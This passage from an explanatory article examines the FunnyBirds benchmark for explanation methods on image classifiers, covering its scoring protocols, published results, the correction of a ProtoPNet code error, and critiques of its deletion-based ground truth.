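All four completeness protocols depend on t. In the example, lowering t from 8 to 4 would add the feet to the list. That can't reduce CSDC and will rarely reduce PC or DC, but it lowers D. Raising t does the opposite. Hesse and colleagues set t automatically by trying 80 values and keeping the one that best balances D against the other protocols.

For Input×Gradient on ResNet-50, the documentation gives a best threshold of about 0.0162, or 1.6% of the total attribution. This is consistent with a grid of 80 evenly spaced values from 1% to 50%, where it would be the second lowest. The threshold is very lenient, since if attribution were spread evenly over all 65,536 pixels, any part larger than about 33 × 33 pixels would count as important.

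The program picks t using the scores, so each method gets the threshold that suits it best. This avoids penalizing a method just because its maps are more diffuse. But it also makes the completeness score a best case, because someone who uses the same method on photographs has no such scores and must choose a threshold some other way.

### Target sensitivity

Target sensitivity (TS) tests contrastivity, which is whether an explanation changes in the right way when the class being explained changes. An explanation that only highlighted the bird's silhouette, for example, would look the same for every species.

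For each image, the program picks two other classes, c₁ and c₂. Each shares exactly two parts with the bird in the picture, and the two pairs don't overlap. Suppose the bird has the tail and wings of c₁ and the beak and feet of c₂. An explanation of the logit for c₁ should put more importance on the tail and wings than an explanation of the logit for c₂ does, and less on the beak and feet. Write PI′ for the summed importance of the pair shared with c₁ and PI″ for the pair shared with c₂. Then

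TS = (1/2N) × Σ_n ( [PI′(e_n, c₁) > PI′(e_n, c₂)] + [PI″(e_n, c₁) < PI″(e_n, c₂)] )

Each image contributes 0, ½ or 1 to the average. Hesse and colleagues chose pairs of parts because two is the most each class can have when five parts are split equally between two classes.

The network might not behave as the species definitions suggest, so the protocol uses only images on which removing the parts shared with c₁ lowers the logit of c₁ more than removing the parts shared with c₂ does, and on which the same holds with the classes swapped. The ground truth therefore depends on both the labeling rule, which supplies the pairs, and the trained model's logits, which are used to check them.

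As with single deletion, guessing would score 0.5. An explanation that is stronger overall for one class also gets 0.5, because it passes one comparison and fails the other. An explanation identical for both classes gets 0, since both comparisons require a strict difference. Attention rollout, which traces how a vision transformer passes information between image patches, can't produce separate maps for separate classes, so it gets 0.

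PIP-Net also scored 0.00 in the tests by Turbé and colleagues. They read this as a sign that its prototypes often miss the features the network uses to tell classes apart. Ties are a likely cause, because an explanation with only two prototypes may assign no importance to the parts in question for either class. If so, the score reflects missing attributions for those parts rather than incorrect ones.

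### Accuracy and background independence

Two of the eight protocols examine only the network and use neither interface function. Accuracy (A) is the share of test images that it classifies correctly, where c_n is the true class:

A = (1/N) × Σ_n [f̂(x_n) = c_n]

It is there because a very simple network may be easy to explain and useless at the task.

Background independence (BI) guards against a different loophole. If a network reacted to everything in the image, a map that marked everything would be an accurate description of it, and D could not penalize the map, because nothing would be unimportant. BI is the share of background objects that the program can remove without lowering the target logit by 5% or more. With B for the average number of background objects per image,

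BI = (1/NB) × Σ_n Σ_b [f(x_n) − f(x_n without object b) < 0.05 × |f(x_n)|]

where b runs over the background objects in the image. Most networks in the original comparison scored 0.99 or 1 on this protocol.

### Combining the scores

The single-deletion score is the correctness score, and target sensitivity is the contrastivity score. The overall result, which Hesse and colleagues call the mean explainability score, averages these two with completeness:

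Completeness = ½ × ( (CSDC + PC + DC)/3 + D )

Mean = (Completeness + SD + TS)/3

In the documentation's sample run, Input×Gradient on ResNet-50 scores 0.735 on CSDC, 0.602 on PC, 0.532 on DC and 0.544 on D. The first three scores average 0.623, and averaging that with D gives a completeness of 0.583. The mean of completeness, SD (0.546) and TS (0.806) is 0.645.

In this mean, SD and TS count for a third each, D for a sixth, and CSDC, PC and DC for an eighteenth each. LIME has no values for SD and TS, so it can't score above a third. Attention rollout can't score above two-thirds. Hesse and colleagues themselves doubt that one number is enough to compare methods properly.

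Published descriptions of the formula also vary. Opłatek and colleagues and *SIC* both describe completeness as a plain average of its four protocols. A plain average would give ProtoPNet 0.84 instead of the 0.75 that Hesse and colleagues report, because ProtoPNet scored much lower on D than on the other three.

The three dimensions come from Nauta and colleagues' list of twelve properties of good explanations. Hesse and colleagues left out compactness because they doubt a program can measure it. For example, a heat map takes up more memory than a complicated formula but is much easier for a person to read. They also left out continuity, the requirement that similar images get similar explanations, though they note that small changes of viewpoint or lighting could test it. Turbé and colleagues later added measures for prototype-based networks, including whether a prototype consistently corresponds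 to the same kind of part and how many prototypes a prediction involves.

They report a mean score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it beats all 24 combinations of network and explanation method in the original comparison, where the best mean was 0.90. However, the original formula averages only completeness, correctness and contrastivity. ProtoFM scores 0.94, 0.72 and 0.99 on these, which gives a mean of 0.88, slightly below the best of the earlier combinations. The mean reaches 0.92 only if it also includes accuracy (0.96) and background independence (0.99).

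## What the FunnyBirds scores showed

In 2023, Hesse and colleagues used these protocols to score 24 combinations of a network and an explanation method. They ran six methods on each of three standard networks: the convolutional networks VGG16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The other six combinations involve two methods that work only on transformers and four networks designed to be easier to explain. All the networks started with weights learned from ImageNet photographs. The researchers trained each one on the birds twice and kept the more accurate version, which classified at least 94% of the test birds correctly.

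### The 24 combinations

Each cell in the first table gives the mean explainability score, then the correctness score. A dash marks a protocol that doesn't apply to the method.

| Explanation method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.70 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.59 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
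| RISE | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| LIME | 0.30 / – | 0.29 / – | 0.30 / – |

The second table covers the remaining six. Chefer LRP traces a class's score back through the layers of a transformer. X-DNN is a ResNet-50 without the constant terms that networks normally add at each layer, so its Integrated Gradients can be computed with little work.

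| Combination | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Chefer LRP on ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| X-DNN | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Attention rollout on ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.76 | – | 0.52 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

These results are three years old, and the last row is wrong because of a coding error. Later papers still compare their models with these results.

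BagNet has the highest mean, 0.90. Hesse and colleagues suggest that heat maps suit BagNet because it processes different areas of the image more independently than other networks do. The scoring suits it for the same reason, since BagNet averages the evidence from small patches and each body part therefore contributes mostly on its own, as the single deletion protocol assumes. This makes its score a poor guide to how well a heat map can describe other networks. Users also can't attach BagNet's explanations to an existing ResNet-50 and would have to replace the model to get them.

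Among the methods that run on all three standard networks, Integrated Gradients had the highest mean scores, between 0.81 and 0.85. Grad-CAM matched it on VGG16 but fell to 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on the transformer, where its contrastivity was 0.48, about chance level. RISE scored well above Input×Gradient on VGG16 and the transformer, and slightly below it on ResNet-50. All six methods scored higher on VGG16 than on ResNet-50, although the two networks were almost equally accurate. Scores therefore depend on both the method and the network, and a ranking from one network may not hold on another.

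Taking the absolute value of every score in Integrated Gradients raised completeness by 0.01 to 0.04 on all three networks. But it lowered contrastivity, from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. Hesse and colleagues propose that negative scores help identify regions that don't belong to the class. They note that earlier tests on individual pixels had favored absolute values.

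### Weak correctness

Correctness was the weakest dimension overall. The median of the 21 correctness scores is 0.65 (LIME has no score). This corresponds to a correlation of 0.30 between the importance an explanation gives the parts and the logit drops from removing them. On ResNet-50, the five standard methods with a correctness score fall between 0.53 and 0.59, or correlations of 0.06 to 0.18, so their rankings of the parts were little better than random.

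Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 has a contrastivity of 0.98, so its maps shift to the right parts when the class changes. It also scores at least 0.88 on each of the three protocols that test whether an explanation includes enough of the important parts. A user could trust such a map to show roughly where the evidence for a species is, but not whether the beak mattered more than the tail.

Hesse and colleagues suggest that the scores may fall short because the methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or because a heat map is too simple a description of what the network does. BagNet's result suggests that some of the shortfall has another cause. Its heat map is close to an exact breakdown of the logit into contributions from patches, yet its correctness is only 0.76, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.52. Removing a wing takes away the wing's contribution but also uncovers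 whatever was behind it. The newly visible pixels contribute evidence too, so even an accurate breakdown can disagree with the deletion results.

RISE on the transformer had the highest correctness score, 0.79. RISE hides areas of the image, as the test does, so it resembles the test more closely than gradient methods do. This similarity can't fully explain the high score, because RISE scored only 0.56 on ResNet-50.

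### Why LIME scored 0.3

LIME's means of 0.29 and 0.30 are misleadingly low because the benchmark has no importance scores for LIME's regions and counts both correctness and contrastivity as zero. The means make LIME look like the worst method by far, but its completeness scores on the three networks (0.91, 0.86 and 0.90) are about level with those of Integrated Gradients (0.95, 0.86 and 0.88).

Hesse and colleagues fairly describe the missing importance scores as a drawback for some uses, since an unranked set of regions doesn't show which part mattered most. But a zero for correctness would normally mean that an explanation ranked the parts in exactly the reverse order, and LIME's marked regions don't rank them at all. Attention rollout has the same problem with contrastivity, where a zero lowers its mean from 0.79 to 0.52.

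### How much the scores vary

Hesse and colleagues compared two training runs of each of the three standard networks, using different random seeds, to see how much chance affects the results. They scored Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient on both runs. The mean score changed by 0.003 to 0.039 between the runs, with the largest changes on the transformer. On the two convolutional networks, it changed by at most 0.023.

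Scores on individual protocols were less stable than the means. For Input×Gradient on the transformer, the deletion check differed by 0.126 between the two runs and the preservation check by 0.120. Using the larger test set of 2,500 images barely changed the means but moved the preservation check for the same combination by 0.106. The mean changes little partly because the preservation check makes up only an eighteenth of it. The automatic threshold probably also contributes, because a gain in distractibility tends to come with a loss on the other completeness protocols, and vice versa.

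Differences of a few hundredths between means should therefore be treated as weak evidence. BagNet's lead over the next-best combinations is 0.04, about the size of the largest change between seeds. The B-cos network scored only 0.01 higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 (0.82 against 0.81), which is weak support for Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that its design makes it easier to explain. The B-cos network also depended more on the background than any other network, with a background independence of 0.87. Grad-CAM's drop of 0.17 from VGG16 to ResNet-50 is much too large to be due to the seed, at least if Grad-CAM varies about as much as the two methods in the stability check. Two runs per network are too few to estimate the variation between seeds reliably.

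### Patches and swaps that don't match

The exact part maps also allow tests made for one kind of explanation. Hesse and colleagues designed two, which both measure coherence, or whether an explanation makes sense to a person. Researchers normally need human volunteers to measure this.

The first test examined ProtoPNet, whose explanations pair a patch of the test image with a prototype, a patch from a training image. The user is supposed to see that the two look alike. If one patch shows a beak and the other a wing, the comparison doesn't help. Of 1,000 test-image patches, 51% touched a part that also appeared in the matching prototype, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts, which is nearly the whole bird.

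Even 510 overstates the number of useful matches, because a patch that covers four or five parts will share a part with almost any prototype that shows part of a bird. If all 185 such patches counted as matches, only 325 matches came from patches small enough to indicate specific parts. Hesse and colleagues note that a study with human participants had reached a similar conclusion about ProtoPNet.

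The second test examined counterfactual visual explanations, a method that Goyal and colleagues introduced in 2019. It takes two images of different classes and looks for small regions of the first whose internal features, when replaced by features from the second, push the network toward the second class. The explanation consists of the swapped regions. A beak exchanged for another beak is informative, and a beak exchanged for a foot isn't. With VGG16, the average number of swaps per image pair that didn't touch the same part in both images was:

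| | Same viewpoint | Different viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Birds differ in one part | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Birds differ in several parts (4.07 on average at the same viewpoint) | 2.75 | 2.62 |

The top left cell is the easiest case, where the birds have the same pose and differ in one part. Swapping that part should be enough, but the method still produced 1.65 swaps between unlike places. Changing the viewpoint, which should make the task harder, slightly reduced that number. The number of differing parts had a larger effect, but birds that differ in more parts may need more swaps overall. Because the results are counts rather than shares, they don't show that a larger fraction of the swaps was wrong.

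### The dispute over ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 should have looked suspicious. Guessing would be expected to score 0.5, and a score as low as 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so ProtoPNet's explanations seemed to rank the parts largely backwards. Hesse and colleagues attributed the result to ProtoPNet's unconvincing similarities and poor localization, but either problem would more naturally produce a score near 0.5.

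Opłatek and colleagues first attributed ProtoPNet's low score to the bounding boxes. To test this, they scored it with summed similarity maps instead. The official code for the ProtoPNet experiment wasn't yet public, so they wrote their own version and trained their own networks. The correctness score was 0.73, and they concluded that the boxes had made ProtoPNet look much less faithful than it was.

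Hesse and colleagues then released their code, and Opłatek and colleagues found a serious error in it. Fixing the error, with the same network and boxes, raised correctness from 0.24 to 0.75 and contrastivity from 0.46 to 0.56. The old and new correctness scores add up to almost 1, as they would if the faulty code had reversed the ranking. Switching from boxes to similarity maps in the corrected code raised correctness further to 0.83 and contrastivity to 0.64.

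In an erratum to their paper, Opłatek and colleagues write that their main conclusions still hold. Similarity maps do still score higher on correctness, contrastivity and distractibility, and lower on the three protocols that reward an explanation for listing many parts, because boxes tend to include parts that the prototype barely responds to. But the size of the effect has changed a great deal. The code error accounts for 0.51 of the 0.59 rise in correctness, and the choice of map for only 0.08. The preservation check score had fallen from 0.91 to 0.40 in their own version of the experiment, but it fell only to 0.84 in the corrected official code.

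Under the original formula, ProtoPNet's mean rises from 0.48 to about 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps. Its correctness, previously the worst of any method, is now 0.83, higher than any correctness score from 2023. Its contrastivity is still poor at 0.64, above only RISE on ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM on the transformer among the combinations with a score.

ProtoPNet's scores also vary with the underlying network. In their own version of the experiment, Opłatek and colleagues found a correctness of 0.73 with ResNet-50, but 0.48 with VGG19 and 0.49 with DenseNet169, both no better than chance. They read this as a trade-off between correctness and accuracy, because the ResNet-50 version was the least accurate of the three (93%, against 96% and 97%). The evidence for a trade-off is thin. VGG19 had much better contrastivity than ResNet-50 (0.80 against 0.50) and, under the original formula,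 a slightly higher mean score (0.65 against 0.64). The erratum gives corrected results only for ResNet-50.

A better score for similarity maps doesn't prove that they show the right places. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) tested ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, on photographs of birds and cars. They found that the standard ways of displaying the prototypes didn't correctly identify the regions the models relied on. Carmichael, Jones and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the heat maps make these models appear to respond to a single object part when they respond to the entire image.

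FunnyBirds alone can't settle that objection. Its correctness score tests the sum over all prototypes of a class, which could rank the five parts well even if many individual patches were misplaced. The patch counts above concern individual prototypes, but they also depend on how the patch is drawn, and a box around a small area of high similarity can cover most of the bird. Opłatek and colleagues rescored the protocols with similarity maps but didn't repeat the patch counts.

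### Prototype models since then

ProtoPNet was the only prototype-based network in the 2023 comparison. In 2025, Turbé and colleagues added PIP-Net, ProtoViT, ST-ProtoPNet (a later variant of ProtoPNet) and their own ProtoFM. The original mean averages three values, and theirs adds accuracy and background independence to make five. The table gives both means and includes ProtoPNet for comparison.

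| Model | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Original mean | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, faulty code | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, boxes | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 | – |
| ProtoPNet, corrected, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 | – |
| PIP-Net | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
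| ProtoViT | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Adding two values that are nearly always close to 1 raises the weakest explanations' scores most, so PIP-Net gains 0.24 and ProtoFM only 0.04. BagNet stays slightly ahead of ProtoFM under either formula (0.94 against 0.92 on five values), but the two are about equal given the variation between training runs.

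ProtoFM is still a clear advance for prototype models. It also takes little compute to train, because it leaves a large pretrained vision network unchanged and trains only a small addition of roughly a million weights. Only this addition can adapt to the cartoon birds, whole or incomplete, whereas the networks in the 2023 comparison learned from incomplete birds end to end.

Turbé and colleagues also measured consistency, or whether each prototype always stands for the same kind of part, on a scale from 0 to 1. PIP-Net scored 1.00, ProtoFM 0.65, ST-ProtoPNet 0.55 and ProtoViT 0.00. Apart from ProtoFM, the models rank in the reverse order by mean score. PIP-Net's prototypes are easy to name but don't account for the differences between classes. ProtoViT scores well on correctness and contrastivity, even though a single prototype may stand for a tail in one image and an eye in another. When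 the researchers removed a training term that ties ProtoFM's prototypes to the pretrained features, its consistency fell from 0.65 to 0.37, but its published mean fell only from 0.92 to 0.90. A model can therefore have a high FunnyBirds mean even if a person couldn't interpret its prototypes.

*Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem directly. Its system, YoursProtoP, lets a user split a PIP-Net prototype that mixes several features into two cleaner ones. The paper uses the FunnyBirds images but none of the protocols. It measures pattern purity, defined as 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of parts in the ten patches that activate a prototype most strongly. If some patches show only a tail, others only a wing, and the rest both, the prototype scores one third. A prototype whose patches all show a red wing together with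 a leg scores 1, although it covers two parts.

The part maps let Michalski and colleagues test the splitting without volunteers. Purity rose as the program split more prototypes, mostly in the first few splits, while the network's accuracy fell. On CUB-200-2011, the photo dataset that inspired FunnyBirds, they split only ten prototypes. Accuracy stayed at 84.3%, and a related purity measure rose from 0.84 to 0.90. Their statement that the method doesn't compromise accuracy therefore holds for a small number of splits. None of these figures is comparable with a FunnyBirds score, because purity measures how consistently each prototype matches a single part, not whether the network relies on it.

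The most recent of these models is ProtoQuant (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, February 2026). It keeps a trained network fixed and matches the features at each image location to the nearest entry in a learned list of prototypes. For FunnyBirds, it uses the ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 that came with the benchmark. *ProtoQuant* reports a score of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent, another prototype model for fixed networks, and 0.48 for ProtoPNet.

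ProtoPNet's score of 0.48 comes from the faulty code, even though two of *ProtoQuant*'s four authors had also co-written the paper that corrected it. ProtoQuant's lead over the corrected ProtoPNet shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.04 with boxes, and ProtoPNet is ahead by about 0.01 with similarity maps. Integrated Gradients had already scored 0.81 and 0.82 on the same two networks in 2023, without any change to them.

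## Whether the computed ground truth describes the model

A low correctness score counts against an explanation method only if the ranking used to judge the method is right. FunnyBirds computes that ranking by removing one part at a time, which can give misleading results if the network combines parts in certain ways.

### The labeling rule and the network

The definitions of the 50 species determine which parts distinguish each one, but a trained network may use only some of those parts. If the tail and wings are enough to identify a species, and the beak, eyes and feet are also enough, two networks could use different sets of parts and both reach 100% accuracy.

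The same problem arises with much simpler pictures. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) place a T near the top left of every image in one class and an L near the bottom right of every image in the other. A network could separate the classes using only the top left. Their reference answer includes both places, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. They accept that a model using only some of those pixels is equally correct, so one of their scores doesn't penalize an explanation for leaving some out. But an explanation that highlighted only the bottom right would also get full marks on that score, even if the network never used that corner.

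Among the FunnyBirds protocols that score explanations, only the controlled synthetic data check bases its reference answer on the labeling rule alone. Single deletion, the preservation and deletion checks, and distractibility all use the network's own outputs. Target sensitivity uses both the labeling rule and the network's outputs. Because the synthetic data check has little weight in the overall mean, nearly all of that mean depends at least partly on the network's own behavior.

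A reference taken from the network's outputs doesn't require an accurate network, because a faithful explanation has to account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who extended part removal to other types of data, computed such a reference for a time-series classifier with a recall of only 0.63, meaning it recognized about 63% of the examples in a typical class.

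### Single deletion on two toy models

Removing the beak shows how far the logit falls when the beak alone is missing. This is a fact about the network, but using it to rank the parts by importance assumes that each part contributes separately. Consider a network that detects a beak signal of 3 and a tail signal of 3, and combines them in one of three ways:

| Logit | Drop without the beak | Drop without the tail | Drop without both |
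|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two signals | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Larger of the two | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Smaller of the two | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the logit is the sum of the two signals, deleting one part at a time measures each part's contribution exactly. If the logit is the larger signal, removing either part changes nothing because the other still provides a signal of 3, so the beak and tail look as unimportant as feet that the network ignores. If the logit is the smaller signal, removing either part lowers it by the full 3. The two drops add up to 6, although the parts together contribute only 3.

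Two of the completeness protocols also conflict for the larger-signal model. Removing the beak or the tail alone doesn't lower the logit by 5%, so the distractibility protocol counts both parts as unimportant and penalizes an explanation that correctly lists them. But the deletion check can pass only if the explanation lists both.

There is good reason to expect FunnyBirds networks to resemble this model. Most species can be identified without the beak, so the training target for images of these species puts all the probability on one class, with or without the beak. A perfectly trained network would give the same probabilities for both versions of the image.

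Removing a part could change a model's logits without changing its probabilities. If removing the beak lowered all 50 logits by 2, the probabilities would stay the same, but single deletion would record a drop of 2. Training does not determine this shared shift, so the recorded drops partly reflect an arbitrary quantity.

### The case for simplifying

Hesse and colleagues defend the assumption that parts contribute separately, although they know it may not hold for the real network. They argue that the only exact description of the network's causal structure is the network itself, which is too complex to understand, so every explanation has to simplify. Earlier deletion tests rely on the same assumption. Most explanation methods also report one importance per feature, and an attribution map cannot show that either of two parts would be enough on its own. In their 2024 work on photographs,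 Hesse and colleagues add that no single level of simplicity is correct for the approximation.

This is a good defense of using a simplified reference, but a method can still score badly just because it uses a different acceptable simplification. Suppose the inputs are a beak signal of 3 and a tail signal of 2.9, the baseline is zero, and the logit is the smaller of the two signals. Integrated Gradients gives the tail 2.9 and the beak 0, because the tail signal is smaller all along the path from the baseline. Single deletion gives both parts 2.9, because removing either one lowers the logit to zero. Integrated Gradients therefore disagrees with the single-deletion reference even when it is computed correctly.

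Some of the weak correctness scores could therefore come from a difference in conventions. The published scores don't show how much.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The idea is to add the parts one at a time, record how much each one raises the output when it joins, and average over every possible order. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the formula for d features:

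φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of features that doesn't include j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the value assigned to S. For a FunnyBirds network, v(S) could be the logit for a bird with only the parts in S, minus the logit for the bare body. Single deletion uses only the term in which all four other parts are present. With five parts, that term has a weight of one fifth.

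In the larger-signal model with two signals of 3, the beak adds 3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.5. In the smaller-signal model it adds nothing if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its value is also 1.5. The tail gets the same value as the beak, and the credit now adds up to 3 in both models. But Shapley values no longer distinguish the two models, although either part is enough in the first and both are necessary in the second. Single deletion does distinguish them, because removing one part leaves the first model's output unchanged and lowers the second's by 3.

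The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the logit is the smaller of the beak and tail signals, plus 2 for the wings. Each signal is 3 when its part is present and 0 when it is removed. Single deletion gives the beak and tail 3 each and ranks the wings last with 2, but Shapley values rank the wings first because the beak and tail get only 1.5 each. Both rankings are valid, since single deletion measures how much the logit drops when each part is removed alone, while Shapley values divide the parts' combined contribution among them.

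Shapley values also depend on how v is defined. Wilming and colleagues worked out Shapley values under four definitions of v for a model with two features, one of which was unrelated to the label. The unrelated feature's value was zero under only one of the four. Rendered images make v easier to define because a bird can be rendered without its beak, so nobody has to invent a value for the missing part. Five parts can be present or absent in 32 combinations, all of which occur in training. Exact Shapley values for the 500 test images would take 16,000 runs of the network, compared with 3,000 for deleting one part at a time.

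### Networks trained on incomplete birds

FunnyBirds trains networks on birds with missing parts. Ordinary classifiers don't train on incomplete objects, so the benchmark arguably tests explanations of unusual networks. This doesn't make the reference wrong, because the explanation and the logit drops come from the same trained network, but it limits how far the scores apply to other networks. Training on incomplete birds encourages a network to use all five parts, whereas a network trained only on complete birds could rely on fewer.

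In 2024, Hesse and colleagues compared networks before and after such training. They further trained networks already trained on ImageNet, blanking out one of 16 square patches in half of the images. The probability ResNet-50 assigned to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, and VGG16's changed by 0.028. The two original networks differed from each other by 0.133. Grad-CAM maps also changed much less with the extra training than they differed between the two networks.

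This is reassuring, but two separately trained copies of ResNet-50 would be a stricter standard of comparison than two different architectures. Similar answers on intact photographs also don't guarantee a similar response to missing evidence, which is what a deletion test measures. With further training, ResNet-50's accuracy on intact photographs rose only from 76.1% to 76.9%, but when Hesse and colleagues blanked out whichever patch hurt accuracy most, it rose from 41.9% to 54.0%.

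### Features that help without predicting the label

A suppressor variable is a feature that is unrelated to the label but helps a model remove noise from a feature that is related to it. *XAI-TRIS* gives the example of background pixels that show how a photograph was lit. A model can use them to correct the object's colors, even though they don't identify the object.

Wilming and colleagues give a minimal example. The label z is either 1 or −1, and the two features are x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η, where η is noise. x₂ alone does not predict the label, but x₁ − x₂ equals z. If the noise is 5, x₁ is 6 for one class and 4 for the other, and subtracting x₂ gives 1 and −1. Without x₂, the model would output 6 and 4, which are both positive, so it would assign both examples to the same class.

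Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Under that definition x₂ has no importance, and a deletion test that gives it credit is wrong. They extend the example so that the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Write c for the correlation and s₁ and s₂ for the standard deviations of the noise. The best linear classifier then has the weights

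w₁ = α and w₂ = −α × c × s₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (c × s₁/s₂)²)

With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, values from one of the paper's illustrations, the weights of x₁ and x₂ are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor x₂ has a slightly larger absolute weight. By the paper's deletion formulas, setting x₁'s weight to zero raises the model's average squared error by 1.02, and setting x₂'s to zero raises it by 0.25. SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), LIME and Integrated Gradients also assign importance to x₂.

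The methods that give x₂ exactly zero all use statistics of the data as well as the model. One multiplies the weights by the covariances of the features, which for x₂ gives

c × s₁ × s₂ × α − s₂² × α × c × s₁/s₂ = 0

The disagreement is about what an explanation is for. An explanation of what the model relies on should include x₂, because the model fails without it, but an explanation of what predicts the label should leave it out. FunnyBirds measures faithfulness to the model, so crediting a suppressor is correct there. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) aims to reduce the credit that suppressors get. An explanation that does this could score lower on a deletion test as a result.

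The distinction matters when someone uses an explanation to repair a model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a shortcut. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it did not predict the class but could still act as a suppressor by helping the network separate the watermark from the animal underneath. A third version had no watermarks in training.

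The shortcut affected the networks. Their AUROC, which measures how well they separate the classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes of test photographs. The attribution maps barely reflected this. All five methods gave the watermarked area roughly twice the average importance, whichever version the network had trained on. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or evenly distributed in training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in its importance. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted couldn't tell whether removing it from the training data would fix a fault or take away something useful.

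The networks may have relied on the watermark in both cases, so these results alone don't prove that the maps were unfaithful. The researchers found stronger evidence when they repeated the experiment with the color coding reversed, so that dark pixels had high values instead of low ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but in Integrated Gradients maps for two of the three training versions, the watermark now lowered the area's importance instead of raising it. Since the pictures held the same information, these maps must depend heavily on how the pixels are encoded.

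*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cautions that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary between fields. In FunnyBirds, background objects could act as suppressors by showing how the random lighting affected the scene. Removing any one of them rarely lowered the logit by 5%, so no single object mattered much to most networks. But if several objects show the same lighting, removing one leaves the others in place, as in the larger-signal model.

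### Models built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) argue that a reference answer derived from the data is trustworthy only if the model is built by hand, because many different models can fit the same data equally well (the Rashomon effect). They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network computes a known function, and also trained ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table gives the mean squared error of Integrated Gradients against the reference importances, and the mean squared error of the trained network's predictions.

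| Task | Explanation error, hand-built | Explanation error, trained | Prediction error, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.032 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.160 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the generally worse results on trained networks to those networks' imperfect predictions. That can't fully explain the results for AND, where the predictions were almost perfect. The AND inputs are always −1 or 1, but Integrated Gradients follows a path through the values in between, where training doesn't constrain the network, so two networks can agree on every valid input and still get different explanations.

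The last row concerns hand-built networks in which one feature cancels another. The gradients inside such a network become zero, and Integrated Gradients gives neither feature any credit. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, which makes it easier to detect. A method's failure on a hand-built network may therefore come from the particular way the network was built. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that results on such networks may not carry over to real ones.

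Knowing every weight doesn't determine how to divide the credit either. In the task where one feature changes another's weight, a person's salary might, for example, count differently toward a credit score depending on their age group. The reference gives all the credit to the salary and none to the age group, because it removes the salary first, and the age group has no effect without it. Shapley values would give the age group half of the difference it makes. On the hand-built network for this task, a sampling version of Shapley values has an error of 0.073, compared with 0.000 for Integrated Gradients. Even exact Shapley values would differ from the reference.

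*XAI-Units* has no hand-built networks for images and instead uses the object's outline as the reference, which comes from the labeling rule. On balanced data, where the background doesn't predict the class, Integrated Gradients placed 95% of its attribution inside the outline for a convolutional network but only 68% for a vision transformer. Comparing the maps with the outline can't show whether the transformer used the background or Integrated Gradients produced less accurate maps for it.

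The Rashomon effect argument against FunnyBirds applies mainly to the controlled synthetic data check. Single deletion measures the network that training produced, whichever of the many possible solutions that is.

### Checks and direct measurements

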